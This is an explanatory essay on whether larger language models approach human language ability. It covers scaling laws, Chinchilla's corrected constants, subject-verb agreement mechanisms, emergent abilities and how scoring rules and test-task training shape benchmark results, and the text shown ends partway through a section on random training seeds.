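# Does Scaling Language Models Close the Gap with Human Language Ability?

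## What would it mean for a larger model to close a gap with human speakers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers have made them much larger, from 117 million adjustable numbers in OpenAI's GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 and 175 billion in the model behind ChatGPT-3.5. Larger models usually do better on language tests, but researchers disagree about what the improvement shows. Some think that a large enough model acquires the abilities of a human speaker. Others think it mostly gets better at exploiting flaws in the tests and recalling text from its training. It might also acquire abilities that work well but work differently from a human speaker's.

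Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) make the sceptical case in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*. They asked three chatbots from 2023 whether sentences were grammatical. The largest did best, but they still concluded that it differed from people in kind, not in scale. They wrote that more training text helps "through the leverage of data artifacts", meaning accidental regularities that let a system find the right answer without having the ability being tested. Testing this claim requires knowing what grows when a developer scales a model and what would count as a difference in kind.

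### What grows

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Suppose the stretch is "The dog that chased the cats", the network gives "is" a probability of 0.1, and the real text does continue with "is". The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. Had the network given "is" a probability of 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The training program then nudges every adjustable number in the network, every parameter, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the loss:

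L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

Nobody tells the network what a noun or a subject is. If it learns to treat subjects differently from other nouns, it does so because that lowers the loss.

Scaling means increasing the parameters, the training text or both, while the method of training stays the same. The loss falls along a fairly regular curve as either one grows. Clean comparisons are fairly rare. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Four of them, from 3.7 to 36 billion, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so differences among them come from size and architecture. The smallest of the six was trained on only 5 trillion tokens and the largest on 15.1 trillion, so those two differ in the amount of training text as well as in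 size.

Even the size of a model or its training text can be measured in more than one way. The 36-billion-parameter model uses fewer than 5 billion of its parameters for any one token, yet it nearly matches a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. About 10 trillion tokens of the training text are synthetic, so a larger training set does not necessarily contain more human writing.

### What else changes between models

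An exam is an odd way to test a base model, which is a network that has only learned to predict text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks include wrong answers to show students a common mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error has therefore done what it was trained to do.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and does not require a larger network. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but it trains on pairs of instructions and good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference tuning, developers train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a checker accepts.

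Post-training can change a model's answers a great deal. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using both the models' answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a network's internal activity. For true and false statements, some of them with negation, the probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again separated the two classes well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. Such gains and losses have nothing to do with scale, and they are weak evidence of how much the network learned from its training text.

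Scores also depend on whether a model reasons before answering, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps first. Users can switch this on and off in many models. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) did so in a test of 31 models on questions about hard sentences, reported in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. With reasoning on, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 25.7 percentage points lower, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 points higher. The researchers could not switch reasoning off in GPT-5, so they compared low effort with high, and it scored 23.6 points higher at high effort. Reasoning is therefore a separate cause of good scores, but its effect depends on the underlying model. Similarly, in experiments with chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining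 to Post-Training* (2026) found that models' loss before reinforcement learning predicted the level they reached after it.

Commercial models combine all three, and outsiders usually cannot separate them. A newer model may not even have had more training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Companies also often withhold the relevant facts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three other developers no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size.

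This weakens the study by Dentella and colleagues as evidence about scale. They compared three chatbots from two companies, with different training data and post-training, but used the number of parameters as their only predictor. They say they cannot tell whether better prediction, human feedback in post-training or both produced the results. They can show only that the best of the three chatbots was also the largest. The two smaller chatbots, at 137 and 175 billion parameters, performed about equally.

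### Differences in kind

If a model scores 80 where people score 90, further scaling may be enough to close the gap. A qualitative gap is a difference in how models and people do the task, and it can appear in at least three ways.

A larger model can match people's scores and still make errors that people do not make. *CogBattery* (2026) argues this from studies of memory and decision making in which people and models showed the same overall effects but made different mistakes. Other model errors are ones that people also make. For example, speakers who have to continue "the key to the cabinets" sometimes say "are", an effect that psychologists call agreement attraction and that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence* (2023) describes. This mistake is not evidence that a model differs from people. Writing "the key are" would be better evidence,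 because that phrase has no plural noun to cause the mistake.

A model may also apply a different rule from people to new cases. Invented words are a useful test because nobody can have memorised the answer. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared the plurals that people and models formed from made-up nouns in several languages. Accuracy was comparable overall, and both sometimes turned "sungus" into "sungi", though only people turned "fomputer" into "computer". However, people had the most trouble with English and the models with Catalan, which hints that people and models may learn similar rules from different experience.

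The last is a difference in how models and people learn, or in how they attach meaning to words. According to Dentella and colleagues, models need far more language than a child hears, receive explicit correction that children do without, and never connect words to the things they stand for. Researchers can study the first two differences by controlling what goes into training. The third is harder to test, since a model might match people on every sentence in a test and still lack the connection. Their evidence on correction is uneven. Post-training does supply it, but they rely partly on ChatGPT-3.5's description of its own training, which is a poor source.

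Since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, linguists have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion, which can suffer from fatigue, distraction or limited memory. Either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves.

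People routinely get the benefit of the distinction between competence and performance. When they misjudge a sentence, Dentella and colleagues attribute the error to limits of memory or attention. They say no theory of such limits exists for models, so it remains unclear what competence models have. This fairly describes the state of the theory, but using it as a scoring rule would decide the comparison in advance, because every human error would count as a performance error and every model error as a lack of knowledge.

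*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. Researchers dispute which is the fairer test of grammar. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looked inside the models instead and found that instruction tuning improved performance but left linguistic competence largely unchanged.

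Test conditions matter just as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often get instructions and practice trials that models don't. The imbalance can also favour the model. In the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, people saw a sentence one word at a time, at 400 milliseconds a word, and then had five seconds to answer. On sentences with one clause nested inside another inside a third, people were right 32% of the time and GPT-5 was right 98% of the time. GPT-5 had the whole sentence available while it answered, so the result may reflect memory more than grammar.

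### One sentence, several ways to get it right

In the sentence "The dog that chased the cats is tired", a system has to choose between "is" and "are", and several different procedures would lead it to "is".

A model could choose the right verb form by finding the subject. In "the dog that chased the cats", it must register that "dog" is singular, carry this past "cats", and use it when the verb comes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced such a route inside Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters. Ten neurons respond to the subject's number, meaning whether it is singular or plural. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, carries the number forward, and eight more neurons adjust the choice of verb. The researchers replaced the activity of these parts with activity from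 a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. The model's preference between the two verb forms shifted 83% as far as it would have if they had changed the subject itself. They had found the route using phrases like "the key to the cabinet", but it also worked in sentences with a relative clause like "that chased the cats", where the figure was 89%. The route is only part of the mechanism, and it failed when the researchers added an adverb.

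Or the system could make the verb agree with the nearest noun to its left. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) presents this rule as the alternative to the subject rule. It works for "The dog that chased the cat is tired" and for most short sentences. But in the example, the nearest noun is "cats", so the rule gives "are".

Real models do use this shortcut. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracks how small models handle phrases such as "the athlete near the bikes" over the course of training. At first the models preferred "is" everywhere because it is more frequent than "are". Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, and got worse at singular subjects with a plural noun in between. After that they improved on all types of sentence. If relative clauses follow the same pattern, a model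 in training would get the dog sentence right, then wrong, then right again, and only the last correct answer would come from matching the verb to "dog".

A correct choice on one sentence therefore proves very little. Yao and colleagues gave credit only when a model chose correctly for both the singular and the plural subject. Up to training step 512 of 143,000, no model reached 2%. By step 2,000, the median across ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model was 96.9%.

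Finally, the system could be repeating a sentence from its training data. It would then get this sentence right but have no basis for choosing the verb after "The otters that chased the goose". In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a model's success recall explains. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, from scratch on Wikipedia, so they knew which subjects and verbs had appeared together in training. On natural sentences, it was wrong 3.3% of the time for pairs that had appeared together and 8.8% of the time for pairs that had not. A system that only looked up pairs would have had to guess on the new ones, and would have been wrong half the time.

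So BERT had something like a rule, but its accuracy also depended heavily on how common each verb form was. In odd but grammatical sentences that the researchers assembled from random nouns and verbs, BERT chose the wrong verb form 62.5% of the time when that form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and 2.2% of the time when the imbalance favoured the right form. Even for this small piece of English grammar, neither a rule nor recall alone explains BERT's behaviour.

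### Three hypotheses about scale

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, ask whether models parse text in a way that carries over to new contexts or exploit artifacts in their training data. Their question omits a third possibility, that a model generalises but not as people do. These are three hypotheses about what scale brings, and they make different predictions.

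| What scale brings | Familiar items | New items | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human ability | Accuracy approaches that of people | Accuracy rises almost as much | Errors come where people also slip, under comparable conditions |
| Only better use of artifacts | Accuracy rises, perhaps past that of people | Accuracy drops towards chance once the artifact is gone | Errors follow the shortcut, such as the nearest noun or the commoner verb |
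| A real but different ability | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Lasting errors where people make none, and success where people fail |

All three hypotheses are consistent with high scores on familiar items, so those scores do little to decide between them. New items are the most useful for distinguishing the artifact hypothesis from the other two. To tell whether a model has a human ability or a different one, researchers need to examine its errors, under test conditions that do not themselves create differences between the model and people.

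The hypothesis that language models have a different ability from people is hard to test if almost any mismatch can count as support. It is more useful when it predicts in advance where the mismatch will appear, for instance that a system with ample memory will cope with nested clauses that defeat human readers.

The answer can differ from one language ability to another. The same model could form plurals much as people do, answer reading questions using a shortcut, and parse nested clauses with more memory than any speaker has. Adding parameters might then close the gap in forming plurals, hide the gap in reading comprehension, and make the model better than people at parsing nested clauses.

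## How does scale improve a model, and what does the average hide?

While a model trains, developers mostly watch its loss, one number averaged over every kind of word and sentence. Researchers often convert the loss L into perplexity:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of 10, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of 2. Researchers normally compute loss and perplexity on text the model was not trained on.

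### The laws of 2020 and 2022

The loss falls so regularly that developers can forecast it before they train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. When the models had plenty of text, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

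L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95 whatever the starting size, so each further 5% cut requires doubling the model again. The depth and width of the network made little difference if N stayed the same. The loss followed a similar law as the amount of text grew, with an exponent of 0.095.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built much larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

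That turned out to be far too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and usually shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run. A model measured halfway through such a schedule performs worse than one trained on a schedule designed to end at that point, so small amounts of text looked less useful than they were.

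Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Ranking the two by parameters alone, as Dentella and colleagues ranked their three chatbots, would put the weaker model first.

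### Working out a loss

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula for both parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

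For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and the text term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would have a size term of 0.038 and a loss of 1.89. Its perplexity would be 6.6 instead of 6.9. Increasing the model's size further could not bring its loss below 1.85 without more text.

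These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points read off a plot in the original paper. They found that rounding had distorted the published constants and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The published constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla.

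| Model | Predicted loss, published constants | Predicted loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Ten times more parameters would lower the loss by about 0.045 with or without the correction. But the correction raises the estimated minimum loss, so Chinchilla's loss could fall by at most 0.16, rather than 0.25.

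The advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original Chinchilla paper was ambiguous about its models' parameter counts, with readings that differed by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under three readings and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

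The formula itself is less well supported. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that it often fits measured losses considerably worse than a small neural network trained to predict them, and they see little theoretical reason for its form. It is still good enough for a rough calculation like the one above.

Developers now deliberately train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a small model trained for much longer is cheaper to run. The four K2-Horizon models that share a recipe were trained on about 600 to 6,000 tokens per parameter.

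### When fresh text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that compute is growing faster than the supply of human writing. Developers can make up the shortfall with synthetic text, as the K2 Team did, or train on the same text several times.

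The 2022 formula assumes that a model sees every token once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual correction, in which each repetition counts for less than the one before. If each pass counted three quarters as much as the previous one, for example, endless repetition would count as at most four times the original text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to about four passes worked almost as well as fresh text. Further passes helped noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the gains ended at 40.

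Even that may be too optimistic, because the repaired formula predicts that the loss will level off, whereas too much repetition raised the loss in the experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026). Xu and colleagues found that a formula in which size and text interact fits repeated data much better than Hoffmann's, which adds their separate effects. They also estimated that masking random parts of the text during training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

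The 2022 scaling laws hold reasonably well while fresh text lasts, but need changing once it runs out. Repeating text has a further drawback for rare grammar, because a construction that appears in 50 training sentences still appears in only those 50 on the tenth pass. The model gets more chances to memorise them but no new examples to generalise from.

### Why does loss follow a power law?

One popular explanation of how scale improves a model starts from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. Other patterns in language may be similar, with some, such as putting "the" before a noun, appearing constantly and others hardly ever. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many such patterns separately, the most frequent first.

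Suppose that the k-th most frequent pattern occurs in proportion to 1/k^(1+a), and that getting any pattern wrong adds the same loss. A model that can learn only the n most frequent patterns gets the rest wrong, and their combined frequency shrinks roughly as 1/n^a. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the loss from these unlearned patterns falls as 1/N^a, which is the size term in Hoffmann's formula. With a = 0.34, learning ten times as many patterns removes just over half of that loss. More text helps in a similar way because it contains enough examples of rarer patterns for the model to learn them. The total loss could fall smoothly even if the model learned each pattern abruptly.

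A power law in the loss is not good evidence for this explanation, though, because the same curve can arise without such a distribution of frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks on random walks through a graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The data contained no power law, but the loss still followed one. When they trained networks on increasingly simplified versions of English, the exponent for network size changed steadily while the exponent for the amount of text stayed near 0.5. They also reproduced several of the main scaling results for real language using two-layer networks that read only 100 tokens at a time, so a smooth loss curve doesn't require a very sophisticated model.

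*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) argues that more training text improves a model by letting it use tokens from further back. The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, falling as 1/n^c. In a text of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent connections of about 1/√D, and a model can learn to use a distant token only if the real connection is stronger than this noise. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)).

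Looking farther back makes the next token easier to predict. If the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as 1/n^g, the avoidable loss falls as 1/D^(g/2c). This assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance well, an assumption the experiments supported.

They measured g and c in two collections of text, calculated the exponent from them, and then compared it with the loss of trained models. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, g was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. At these values, training on ten times as much text lets a model use text 3.7 times farther back and removes about 35% of the avoidable loss. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the measured curves, though they had not adjusted any constant to fit them.

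This is the strongest explanation so far of the text exponent, because it makes a numerical prediction that could have failed. It also fits how models learn agreement, since small models match the verb to the neighbouring noun before they learn to find a more distant subject. But the experiments covered usable distances of only a few tens of tokens. We don't yet know whether the same mechanism dominates in models trained on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

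### A rare construction barely changes the average

Suppose that a construction occurs once in a million tokens, and that a model that has not mastered it pays 3 extra units of loss each time. That means giving the right token about a twentieth of the probability it should have, which is a serious error. Mastering the construction would lower the average loss by

3 / 1,000,000 = 0.000003

Making Chinchilla ten times larger would lower its loss by about 0.045, as much as mastering 15,000 such constructions would. Nobody could tell from the total loss whether the model had mastered this particular one. The model could even get worse at it while the loss improved, as Michaelov and Arnett's small models did for a time on some cases of agreement.

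The model may still be able to learn the construction. It would occur about 1.4 million times in Chinchilla's training text, which may be enough. Whether scale leaves some constructions unlearned is a separate question that requires testing those constructions directly.

Chinchilla's results show a milder case of the same problem. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every section of a large and varied collection of text, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have included some of the test text. It also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests for language models. It did worse on the other four, including "crash blossom", which is about ambiguous newspaper headlines.

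### How well does loss predict test scores?

Estimates of how often task scores improve predictably vary widely. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as loss fell, went up and down, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

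The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a set of conversational questions. The models trained on RedPajama scored higher than those trained on C4 when the two had the same loss on C4, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025) got much better predictions by fitting a curve directly from training compute to accuracy, without using the loss. On 12 well-known benchmarks, they predicted the scores of larger models, with up to 17 billion parameters, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics problems.

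They had made the problem easier by keeping the mixture of training text and the number of tokens per parameter fixed, ignoring runs that scored within 5 points of chance when fitting the curve, and predicting results only for models with at most 6.7 times as much compute. Good forecasts under these conditions do not contradict the irregular results that Lourie and colleagues found on more varied tasks.

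Keeping the training text fixed seems especially important when judging a model's ability from its loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on other datasets and tasks. The training text determined the relationship, while model size and even large changes in architecture generally had little effect. Drawing on this work, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that loss tracks ability if the training text stays the same. Two models with equal loss may have quite different abilities if they learned from different text. The survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adds that loss can stop tracking ability altogether when a test is unlike the training text.

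Some of the information that the average discards is useful for predicting how a model will improve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, built a small network that forecasts a model's later scores on 66 tasks from its early scores and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits a curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points even though the researchers gave it the true later loss.

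Most of that improvement may come from the early scores rather than the individual tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried a version of their network that saw only the early scores, and it did nearly as well on many tasks. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, its error was 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for the full network and 1.8 for a version given average probabilities. On 8 of the 10 benchmarks they report separately, adding the averages made the forecasts worse than using the early scores alone.

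Lower loss is linked to better grammar mainly when models differ greatly in scale. Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed studies of English-language models in *Language Model Behavior* and found that grammar generally improved with more parameters and more training text. Models with lower perplexity also tended to have better grammar, but this relationship was unclear among models of the same size.

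## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities seem to be absent from small models and present in large ones, with very little in between. Such a jump in a language ability would look as if a model had stopped guessing and begun to do something new. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions, including a looser one that covers anything a model can do without explicit training, however gradually it learned to do it.

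Some of the best-known examples of seemingly sudden gains are in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The loss fell smoothly over the same range.

An example closer to language is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or next-token objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that processes text in both directions. But when Google scaled PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, its score rose well above chance, so GPT-3's failure had not shown a limit on scaling.

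Wei and colleagues thought the model size needed for an ability could change, because a smaller model might acquire the same ability from better training text.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

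| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 79. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A small test makes the jump look sharper, since a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

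Tokens are not independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic results were much as this calculation predicts. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They compared only four models, and the largest two had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap so wide that even gradual improvement can look sudden.

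Sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The scoring rule ignores how close the choice was. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26 gets no credit, while a slightly better model that reverses those numbers gets full credit. If many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model size, the score jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench were scored either this way or by all-or-nothing matching.

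Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this on six BIG-bench tasks, where the loss on the right answers improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. So both sides agree that small models can improve in ways that the usual scores don't show, but they disagree about whether this explains every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that it may not.

Berti and colleagues raise a good objection to counting wrong tokens. A smooth fall in the count does not prove that a model is gradually learning to add, because an answer with few wrong tokens can still be far off. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Some of their counterevidence is weaker. They cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching runs of words, but Schaeffer and colleagues show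 that BLEU can turn a small change in accuracy into a large change in score.

### Thresholds that remain under other scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in test scores as the loss fell instead of as the model grew. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, no model beat guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

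Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A smaller model could therefore cross the threshold by training for longer.

Du and colleagues still found the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval when they scored the probability of the right option instead of the final choice. They also tried the Brier score, where lower is better, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

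A model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that is always certain of option A has an average score of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Neither model's answers depend on the question. The models in the experiment improved on this measure before the threshold, but they beat 0.75 only after it. Du and colleagues suspect that the same is true of the smooth LaMDA curves, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had adjusted those scores.

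This is good evidence that scoring rules do not explain every threshold, but weaker evidence of a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

In another experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into web text. When the biographies fell below a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even if each fact appeared thousands of times. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for model size. Both thresholds appeared in the loss, which has no cut-off between right and wrong answers. The experiment tested isolated facts, and a model might learn a grammatical pattern differently.

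### Practising for the test

A model can also fail a test because it has not learned how to take it. Developers increasingly include question-and-answer material in the training text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leaking the test, which puts the actual test questions into the training text, because it better prepares the model for any test of that type.

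They measured the effect of such practice, and adjusted for it, as follows:

1. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K.
2. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. For the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.
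3. They gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions written for other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.
4. They tested all the models again. The newer models' lead had shrunk to 0.5 points on each test.

To check the method, the researchers first gave copies of the older models some practice. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received the full additional training, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

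Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found evidence that leaked questions were not the main cause. They used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in which a model's answer is normally the one it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from. If newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

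The additional training also removed most of the apparent emergence. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10^22 arithmetic operations of training, roughly the amount used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly the amount used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after it. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score had not removed the apparent emergence.

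On MMLU, this suggests that small models had already learned some of the answers but could not handle the format, because questions from other tests are unlikely to have taught them much about MMLU's many subjects. The result on GSM8K is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could well teach a model some mathematics.

The multiple-choice format cannot explain all of the thresholds either. RACE, one of the tests Du and colleagues used, is also multiple-choice, but scores on it improved from the start. The researchers think this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies an article containing the information needed to answer.

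The wording of the prompt matters too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claim of emergence with and without worked examples. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues did this on 22 tasks in 2023 and found that, without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. These were early models, but the second exception suggests that grammar may depend less on worked examples than reasoning does.

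### Training the same model again

Developers usually train one model of each size. They start it with random parameter values and usually shuffle the training text. To see how much this randomness matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same models from many different random starts. In one experiment, they trained about 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing.

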